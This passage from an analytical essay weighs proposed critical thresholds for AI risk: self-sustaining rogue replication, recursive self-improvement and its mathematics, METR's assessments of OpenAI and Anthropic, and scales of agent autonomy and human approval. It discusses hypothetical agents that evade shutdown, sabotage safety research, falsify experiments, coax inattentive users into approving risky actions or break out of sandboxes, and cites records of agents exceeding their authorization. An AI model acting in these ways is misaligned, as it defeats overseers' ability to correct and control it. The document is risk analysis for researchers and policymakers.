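A self-sustaining population would be far more frightening if people could never get rid of it. The case for treating ARA as a point of no return starts from models whose weights are public. Once thousands of people have downloaded such a model, no government can delete every copy. If the model can also support itself and adapt to attempts to shut it down, anyone can start it running, and it can spread again from a single place where it survives. Shutting down the internet would not remove copies stored on private computers, and it would cut off the supply chains that feed cities.

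The other half of the case is that the agents would evolve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies that are better at avoiding detection, making money and resisting interference will replace the rest. Over many generations this would favour agents that are good at surviving and pursue little else, whatever their designers intended. People who hold this view mostly expect the first self-sustaining agents to be a nuisance that nobody can eradicate, like an endemic virus, rather than to kill everyone. They worry about the descendants of those agents. Many also accept that early versions might adapt so badly that a determined effort could wipe them out.

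The argument that rogue agents would be hard to eradicate is strong, but the argument that they would cause a catastrophe is weaker. Old computer viruses still circulate on neglected machines without endangering civilisation, because defenders limit their spread and effects. To threaten humanity, rogue agents would have to improve at least as fast as the agents working against them. They would have to do so with little computing power while hiding from the authorities, whereas the leading laboratories have enormous data centres and the support of the law. Rogue agents rich enough to compete would be spending sums that banks, tax authorities and police forces tend to notice. A superintelligence might overcome these obstacles, but an agent of roughly human ability probably could not.

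Hardware is a further obstacle for the most capable models, which run well only on expensive specialised machines whose owners have strong reason to notice unauthorised use. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers, which are often badly protected, and could do serious damage to hospitals and other organisations with poor security. But they would face defences that use better models, at least where organisations had installed them.

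Competition with the laboratories offers less protection against rogue agents if the laboratories stop developing AI. If governments agreed to slow development because nobody had worked out how to make AI safe, companies would obey but rogue agents would not, and the fear of falling behind them would make a pause harder to sustain. Sceptics answer that governments able to enforce a pause on the world's richest companies could also cut off rogue agents' supply of computers. That seems right about large operations but less convincing about small ones. Unlike a laboratory, a few hundred scattered groups of agents would have no buildings, staff or known address, and states have often failed to eliminate human networks of that kind.

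People also disagree about how much natural selection would add. Evolution is slow compared with deliberate design, so laboratories ought to improve their models much faster than natural selection could improve rogue ones. But enthusiasts might do some of the design work for rogue agents by publishing smaller, cheaper versions of the models those agents run on.

People might not try to stop such agents. A self-funding agent that obeyed the law, paid its bills and did decent work would look much like a small business, and its customers might not care that it was an AI. Politicians would have little reason to spend money on shutting it down, and even less to act against one in another country. In the model, *h* could stay close to zero for years because nobody had chosen to raise it. The agents might then spread widely before they did anything alarming enough to change people's minds.

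### What the threshold is good for

Even if self-sustaining agents are not especially dangerous in themselves, the ability to become one may be a useful sign of other abilities. Several researchers think ARA was originally meant as such a sign, and that people later mistook it for the threat itself. A competent software engineer could probably do everything ARA requires, such as renting a server and doing paid work online, whereas a takeover would require hacking, deception or strategy at or beyond the level of the best human experts. On this view, an agent that can't keep a rented computer running is very unlikely to be able to overthrow governments, but one that can sustain itself might still be a long way from endangering humanity.

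When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it similarly treated "rogue replication" as one of two precursors of a serious risk of AI takeover. An agent capable of rogue replication can acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of people, and can evade attempts to shut it down. This threshold is closer to a runaway point than the 2023 one, because the definition includes evading shutdown. The other precursor is self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off rapid growth in capability.

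The model had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR projected that even on aggressive assumptions OpenAI's agents would stay below 20 hours for the following six months. METR considered rogue replication very unlikely at that level. An agent evading fraud investigators and police would have to carry out long, complicated operations reliably, and agents did worse in messy real settings than on tests. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made disastrous mistakes when they had to stock a vending machine. The projection extended only to the spring of 2026 and assumed that no breakthrough would change the trend. The argument from unreliability doesn't depend on that date, but it is reassuring only while agents remain unreliable.

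METR concluded that the risk of takeover is probably low if agents have neither precursor ability, but that doesn't mean the risk is high once they have one. Failing a replication test is also weak evidence that an agent is safe if it doesn't need to support itself. A company already provides its own agents with computers, electricity and passwords, and they could sabotage its safety research or its security without earning any money. Such agents might be dangerous well before they could survive on their own. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a proposal to analyse whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm and get away with it.

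## Self-improvement as a threshold

An AI agent could also contribute to its own improvement by doing AI research. Better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Some writers think the critical point comes when this loop can keep speeding up without extra help from people.

### Chain reactions and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with nuclear fission in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The neutron multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if the factor is below one and grows exponentially if it is above one. Adding a little uranium moves the factor smoothly past one, though each collision works as before. A smooth trend in AI, such as steady growth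 in the length of task that agents can complete, therefore does not guarantee smooth consequences.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has a threshold of this kind. The two brains have the same main parts, and the human one is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans went to the moon. AI systems can grow much more in a short time. GPT-3 was over a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows which change made the difference in humans, so nobody can tell how far AI is from an equivalent. It may have been language, but AI systems have had some command of language from the start.

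Carlsmith cautions that being cleverer is evidently not enough for control. Humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, but chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, although they are much cleverer than mice. One explanation, which would favour a threshold, is that control requires some absolute level of ability that humans reached and chimpanzees did not. Another is that humans gained control through what large societies accumulated over thousands of years, long after human brains had stopped growing. In that case, the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence about what happens when a single AI system becomes slightly more capable.

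Yudkowsky and Soares write that "thresholds don't matter all that much, in the end." Their argument depends only on AI getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. A threshold would affect how much time people have. Our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and about two days to travel the rest, so anyone who waited for the halfway mark before paying attention would have had about two days left.

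### The mathematics of the loop

Unlike fission, research tends to get harder as it proceeds, because people make the easy discoveries first. Gains from better AI have to outpace this growing difficulty, and a short calculation based on a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones shows when they do. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study a possible explosion in AI software, use a version of this calculation, as do several economists.

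Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. When *A* doubles, half the computing power is enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the improvement between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700, judging by the training needed to match GPT-2. Let *L* be the amount of research input. The model is then

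growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research input speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times the input only doubles the speed, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same research input produces half the growth rate once *A* has quadrupled.

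Now suppose that AI does all the research and that its research input grows in proportion to *A*, since better software gets more research out of the same computers. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β).

Progress speeds up as software improves if the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than one, and slows down if *r* is less than one. In steady growth, *r* is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research input, so researchers can estimate it from past data.

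Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ − β is 0.3, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before, and if it is −0.3, each takes 1.23 times as long. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| λ − β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |
| 0.03 | 10 months | 9.1 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years |
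| −0.03 | 14 months | 11 years |
| −0.3 | 6.5 years | 30 years |

In the top row, the doubling times add up to only 5.3 years however many doublings there are, so the formula implies that software becomes infinitely good by then, though something would obviously stop it first. In the middle rows, *r* passes one, but a world just above that threshold looks much like a world just below it for about a decade.

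*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that allows for delays and waste. Its multiplication factor is the boost that better AI gives to later research, times the share of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next system, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If nothing is wasted, the factor equals *r*. The factor can pass one at any level of ability, because it depends on the whole research operation, including the people in it. In this model, spending more money speeds up progress without changing the factor.

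The delays make research a much slower chain reaction than fission. With a factor of 1.01, the number of neutrons doubles in about 70 generations, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation of AI research takes six months, the time needed to build a new model, a gain takes at least 35 years to double at the same factor. To run away quickly, research would need a factor well above one or a much shorter cycle.

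### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* at about one, because software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of research staff and the computing power for experiments. But these inputs are uncertain. One study they cite found that efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements at every stage of development are counted. If research input triples each year, that would make *r* about 2. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research input is growing faster than the estimate assumes, *r* is lower.

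Even an *r* above one would not be enough to sustain the loop today, because people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply *r* by the effect of better software on an AI system's capability and by the effect of greater capability on research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, about 60 per cent of that threshold. They add that the figure has been rising and could soon pass 15 per cent.

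The main objection to runaway self-improvement is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other development work, as opposed to final training runs, took up about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no more chips, their experiments would face long waits for computing time. Cleverer researchers might need fewer experiments or learn more from small ones, and how far they could do so is perhaps the most important unknown. One attempt to measure this from AI companies' responses to changing prices was inconclusive.

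Uneven automation could also stall self-improvement. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that stage ten times as efficient, training would still need 55 per cent of the original computing power. Even if that stage needed no computing power at all, training would still need 50 per cent. Some methods are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows until AI learns to help with the bottleneck.

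These limits can ease as better AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data. This loop is slower than the software loop because factories and power stations take time to build, but it eases the shortage that would otherwise stop the software loop. Companies also learn from one another. Burtsev shows that self-improvement can run away across an industry even if it would not within any single company. If each of two companies turns an improvement into 0.7 of a further improvement for itself and 0.4 for its rival, their joint factor is 1.1, although each company's own factor is only 0.7.

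### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence from inside a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

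METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

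METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year, but the evidence for that, which bears most directly on *r*, is not public.

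One plausible explanation gives AI-run research a smaller role. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by trial and reward (reinforcement learning) to work through problems at length. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by a similar amount. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit later. The best models overall are not now improving four times as fast as before 2024, as they should be if AI-run research had added a second doubling to the first.

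Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this account. It dates the earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. However, one of its four measures showed no acceleration. METR's attribution still deserves some weight, because its staff saw data that nostalgebraist did not.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

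OpenAI's own data show a larger jump on a narrower measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), examined the losses OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same body of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

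In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas from human researchers and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. This would produce a sharp bend in the curve without any help from AI. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation.

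Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Two broader indexes of capability show no matching break in OpenAI's trend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports one possible explanation for this gap, which METR offered in December only as a hypothesis: models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. A sevenfold change in one measure of text prediction is therefore poor evidence that research as a whole has sped up sevenfold.

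### Why doubling the pace does not prove a runaway

Even if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled and that AI is the cause, the self-improvement loop could still be too weak to sustain itself. A pile of uranium with a multiplication factor of 0.5 cannot run away. Each neutron fed into it leads to half a neutron, then a quarter, then an eighth, for a total of two, counting the original. AI research can work the same way. If each improvement leads to half as much further improvement, and the company keeps adding people and chips at its usual rate, progress settles at twice its old pace.

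A loop with strength *s* below one multiplies the pace of software progress by 1/(1 − *s*). Doubling the pace of overall progress requires more than doubling the pace of software progress, because part of the total comes from growth in computing power, which has not sped up to match. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software progress must speed up by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3. The formula then gives a loop strength between 0.6 and 0.67, close to the 0.6 implied by the figures from Cunningham and colleagues. The match may be a coincidence, since one year is too short for the pace to settle. Either a loop well short of a runaway or one already past that threshold could produce everything METR measured.

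Cotra nevertheless finds the result alarming. Ideas and experiments both contribute to software progress, and if they matter equally, making software progress two or three times as fast requires a four- to ninefold speed-up of the researchers. Because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the speed-up needed by now is about tenfold, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on *r* and the bottlenecks, neither of which can be determined from the doubling alone.

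### Danger or only speed

Passing *r* = 1 changes how fast ability grows, while the risk curve describes how dangerous each level of ability is. Danger could therefore rise quickly once research passes the runaway point, even if the risk curve has no steep rise anywhere. Passing that point need not be irreversible. A company that noticed the acceleration could switch the machines off, and in Burtsev's model a runaway can end by itself when research becomes too hard.

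*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets one threshold for the automation of research and another for rapid improvement, both of which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts. A company reaches the first when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software researchers and engineers. At that point agents could sabotage safety research or use the company's computers for their own projects. Neither danger requires *r* to be above one, because agents can falsify an experiment just as well when progress is steady.

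AI agents reach the second threshold when they can rapidly improve themselves or other systems to a catastrophic level, for example within a year. Clymer and colleagues define that level as the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to do this using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. The workshop paper says this may never happen. It also describes both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", meant to help researchers and officials agree on what to prepare for and by when.

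Unlike *r* = 1, this second threshold specifies how far the improvement goes and how long it takes. Suppose software efficiency is doubling every two months when AI takes over the research, and λ − β is −0.3. Progress slows from the start, yet software still becomes about sixteen times as efficient in the first year. If λ − β is instead 0.03 and the first doubling takes a year, progress accelerates, but efficiency only doubles in that time. People would have far less time to react in the first case, even though progress is slowing.

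Speed can still make the same abilities more dangerous. Clymer and colleagues worry that safety methods and governments will fall behind, partly because nobody outside a company may know what its internal agents can do. If people need six months to respond to each doubling, and λ − β is 0.3 with a first doubling of one year, they start to fall behind at the fifth doubling. Developers would also have less chance to catch an AI that deceives clumsily before they built one that deceives well. If one company's research sped far ahead, its rivals' AIs might be too weak to help contain a disaster. A stolen model might also keep improving until it became dangerous, though the experiment bottleneck would severely limit a thief with few computers.

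The danger of a runaway also depends on which abilities it improves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. AI learns fastest where it can easily check its answers, as in programming and mathematics, so its research ability could improve much faster than its judgement in messy human affairs. This would limit some routes to catastrophe, such as a long political conspiracy, but would give less protection against hacking, where an agent can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked.

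In practice, a company can come close to a research threshold without much immediate danger. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in early November 2026 that it might be about to meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning line, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

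## Operation without human input and scales of autonomy

Another proposed critical point is when an agent acts without any person directing or approving what it does. An agent would have to change to learn to survive on its own or speed up AI research, but reaching this point takes only a change of settings. For example, a programmer can tick a box so that the agent no longer asks before every command.

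Whether the agent has then become more autonomous depends on the definition of autonomy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes two common ones: the absence of human oversight, and the ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it. An agent can have either without the other. A script that restarts a crashed server every night runs without oversight but can't handle anything unexpected, while a very capable agent may have to ask permission for every action.

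### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by how much control the AI model has over how a program runs. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it controls which tool to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth, which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

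Mitchell and colleagues argue against the highest level of autonomy because developers can no longer rule out particular actions in advance. At the lower levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can add what they left out. Guardrails cover only the situations that people thought of, and the agent can keep creating processes that fall outside them. Steps that look safe individually may also combine into something harmful. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy could let a system override human control, and they find no clear benefit that offsets this risk. Some people hope that fully autonomous AGI would help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control over AGI too.

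They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. But those computers could hardly plan, so the example doesn't show a level of planning ability at which danger begins.

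Mitchell and colleagues also hold that risk grows with every level, as users give up more control. Their ban on full autonomy is therefore a decision about where to draw a line on a continuous scale of risk, although their point about self-written code suggests a larger jump at the last level. They collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, listed fourteen values such as privacy and accuracy, and reasoned about how rising autonomy would affect each one. They did not measure harm at any level. For some values, including efficiency, they expect the benefits to grow along with the risks.

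Their line is also hard to locate. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run new code, often inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. If the sandbox counts as a constraint, those agents are not fully autonomous. But how well a sandbox holds depends partly on how good the agent is at breaking out, so whether an agent is fully autonomous also depends partly on its ability.

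### What the scales measure

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Newer scales for AI agents look alike, and many have five levels, but some grade what an agent can do, others what it is allowed to do, and others what its user does.

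Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, grade how people and AI share the work:

- **Level 0, No AI:** a person does everything.
- **Level 1, Tool:** the person controls the task and hands over minor chores, such as checking grammar.
- **Level 2, Consultant:** the AI does something substantial, such as summarising documents, but only when asked.
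- **Level 3, Collaborator:** the two work as equals and agree on goals and tasks together.
- **Level 4, Expert:** the AI leads, while the person gives guidance or does parts of the job.
- **Level 5, Agent:** the AI is fully autonomous.

Morris and colleagues say that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. They give examples of new risks at each level, from loss of skills at level 1 to misalignment and concentration of power at level 5. Their top level assumes that the AI acts in line with human aims without constant oversight and consults people when appropriate. An unreliable agent left running overnight would not fit that description but might well be more dangerous than one that did.

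*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. It illustrates them with an agent that has the same model, tools and request at every level. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. At L1, the user is an operator who plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At L2, the user is a collaborator who divides the work with the agent and can take over at any time. At L3, the user is a consultant, and the agent leads but asks for opinions and preferences. At L4, the user is an approver, and the agent asks for input only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At L5, the user is an observer who can only read the agent's log and press an emergency off-switch.

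Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. They propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which a given agent may run in a given setting. But their suggested test measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its ability. Testers would first run the agent alone and then add help until it reached a pass mark, and an agent that passed alone would get L5. A product designed to stop for approval at every step could score L5 if its model could have finished without stopping.

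OpenAI's five stages, reported in the news in July 2024, grade only what AI can do. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), the stages are, in order, chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems at a human level, agents that take actions, "innovators" that aid invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Quartz reported that third-stage agents could act for "several days" on a user's behalf. But an AI able to run an organisation could still be required to get a person's approval for every decision.

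Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, all of them at the oil company ExxonMobil, use two scales to keep these things apart. The capability scale runs from C1, a tool such as a pattern-recognition model, through advisers (C2) and junior operators (C3) to senior operators that plan open-ended work from a goal (C4) and managers that run whole operations (C5). The permission scale runs as follows:

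- **A1:** the agent does a single bounded task when someone calls on it.
- **A2:** it gives advice, and people do everything else.
- **A3:** it acts under supervision, with approval or some way to undo or limit mistakes.
- **A4:** it works towards a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves the steps.
- **A5:** it makes decisions under a policy that people set beforehand.

A system's capability limits how much permission it makes sense to grant, but the company can grant less. One of its systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but run it at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong decision about equipment once it is down a well.

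Another scale, created for programmers by the software engineer Steve Yegge, runs from using no AI to building a system that directs many agents. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes it as a measure of how much a programmer trusts a single agent. In 2026, Anthropic instead scored individual actions separately for autonomy and risk.

### One coding agent, run two ways

Suppose a programmer wants to move a website to a newer version of its database. In the first run, she plans the work herself, asks a coding agent for one command at a time, and approves each command before it runs. In the second run, the next evening, she gives the same agent the whole job on a copy of the site and goes to bed, with a log of its actions and an off-switch in place. The agent's model, tools and planning ability are the same in both runs. The table shows roughly where each scale would place each run.

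| Scale | Approval at every step | Unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, sharing of work | 1, Tool | 5, Agent |
| Feng and colleagues, user's role | L1, operator | L5, observer |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A1 | A4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | C4 |
| OpenAI's stages | 3, agents | 3, agents |
| Mitchell and colleagues, model's control | 5, if new code is enough | 5, if new code is enough |

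The last row is awkward for an argument about human control, because Mitchell and colleagues do not use approval to define their levels. By their reasoning, the first run is clearly preferable, but their scale may put both runs at the same level.

Running the agent unattended therefore moves it to a different, presumably higher, risk curve. How much higher depends on how many bad steps the programmer would have stopped. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved an agent's actions step by step still allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40 per cent.

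Suppose the database job takes 200 commands, and each has a one in a thousand chance of doing serious damage. An unattended agent has about an 18 per cent chance of doing such damage at least once. A careless approver who lets through 40 per cent of the damaging commands reduces that to about 8 per cent, and a careful one who lets through only 5 per cent reduces it to about 1 per cent. Replacing the careful approver with the careless one multiplies the risk by nearly eight, yet the agent stays at the same level on the scales. Removing the careless approver moves the agent up several levels, although the risk only slightly more than doubles.

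*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 130 of 203 developers, or 64 per cent, often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. This was more common among developers who gave agents more freedom in planning and security work, so approval may provide the least scrutiny where people delegate the most. The problem arises partly because requests are frequent and sometimes unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

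Better planning could weaken approval further. Longer and cleverer plans are harder to check, and Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent with the wrong aims could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also point out that an agent able to earn its own income after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click, which is a problem for any safety policy that tests only whether an agent can earn income without human input. If approvers can't follow what they are approving, the curves for supervised and unattended agents would move closer together as ability rises, and human approval would protect people less from the more dangerous agents.

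Agents also do things that nobody permitted. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and lists fourteen kinds of trigger, only two of which involve an attack. Withdrawing permission may not end an agent's access. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot kept supplying stored content from more than 20,000 software repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private. Lowering an agent's official autonomy level may therefore not reduce what it can reach.

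### How far people let agents run

The largest body of field data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Part of the data covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks a person to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had moved from checking each step to watching the agent and stepping in. The higher rate might also mean that they gave the agent harder jobs, which need more correction.

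Most unattended stretches were short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between the autumn of 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, without a jump when Anthropic released a new model. This suggests that habits, products and the choice of tasks contributed much to the rise, and Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

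Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that its customers had built. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. These classifications were made by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower. The sample also covers only one company's models, and nearly half of it is software engineering.

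Later surveys show that organisations remain cautious. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers, which found that use of agents had risen sharply but most organisations still limited their autonomy. VentureBeat asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In July, 75 per cent said yes, compared with 56 per cent in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Part of such a large fall in one month may be chance, but it does show that organisations can allow agents less autonomy even as the agents become more capable.

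### Whether the levels follow danger

Anthropic's scores for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10, show that autonomy alone predicts danger poorly. Agents that ran routine health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while agents that moved containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 and 4.8. Few groups of actions scored high on both, and Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest were security tests. The risk scores are Claude's estimates of how bad a mistake could be, not records of harm.

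*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) shows no clear trend in harm as autonomy increases, once its figures are adjusted for the type of case. In its main set of records, real harm occurred in 7 of 83 cases involving assistants (8 per cent), 2 of 25 involving agents that needed approval (8 per cent), 40 of 169 involving semi-autonomous agents (24 per cent) and 32 of 59 involving fully autonomous ones (54 per cent). But these groups contain different types of case. Of the 83 assistant cases, 57 are flaws that someone reported responsibly, and only one of those involved real harm. More than half of the fully autonomous cases are incidents in the wild or safety failures, which nearly always involved harm. Adjusting the full catalogue to give every group the same mix of case types gives shares of 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, though the registry includes a warning that some of the categories behind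 these figures contain only one or two cases. It also leaves out jobs on which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often agents at each level do harm.

None of these scales sets its levels using evidence about danger. Morris and colleagues define theirs by how people and AI work together, and add examples of risk. Zheng and colleagues consider risk when they choose a level for a particular system, but they settled on five levels because that number was practical for company reviews. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is the most exact, with numerical conditions for each level. To count as "self-improving", for instance, an AI has to keep gaining ability in at least one field for at least seven days in a row. These conditions measure performance, and an AI could meet them without becoming more dangerous.

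Better evidence would require developers to publish far more about how their agents fail. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 widely used agents, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Only four agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations.

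## Whether gradual gains in planning can bring sudden danger

Even if agents' planning improves gradually, as MacAskill expects, the danger could grow quickly. Safety depends on how often an AI can outwit the people trying to stop it, and that could go from hardly ever to nearly always in a fairly short time, even if the AI's intelligence rises by the same amount every month.

### Winning a contest

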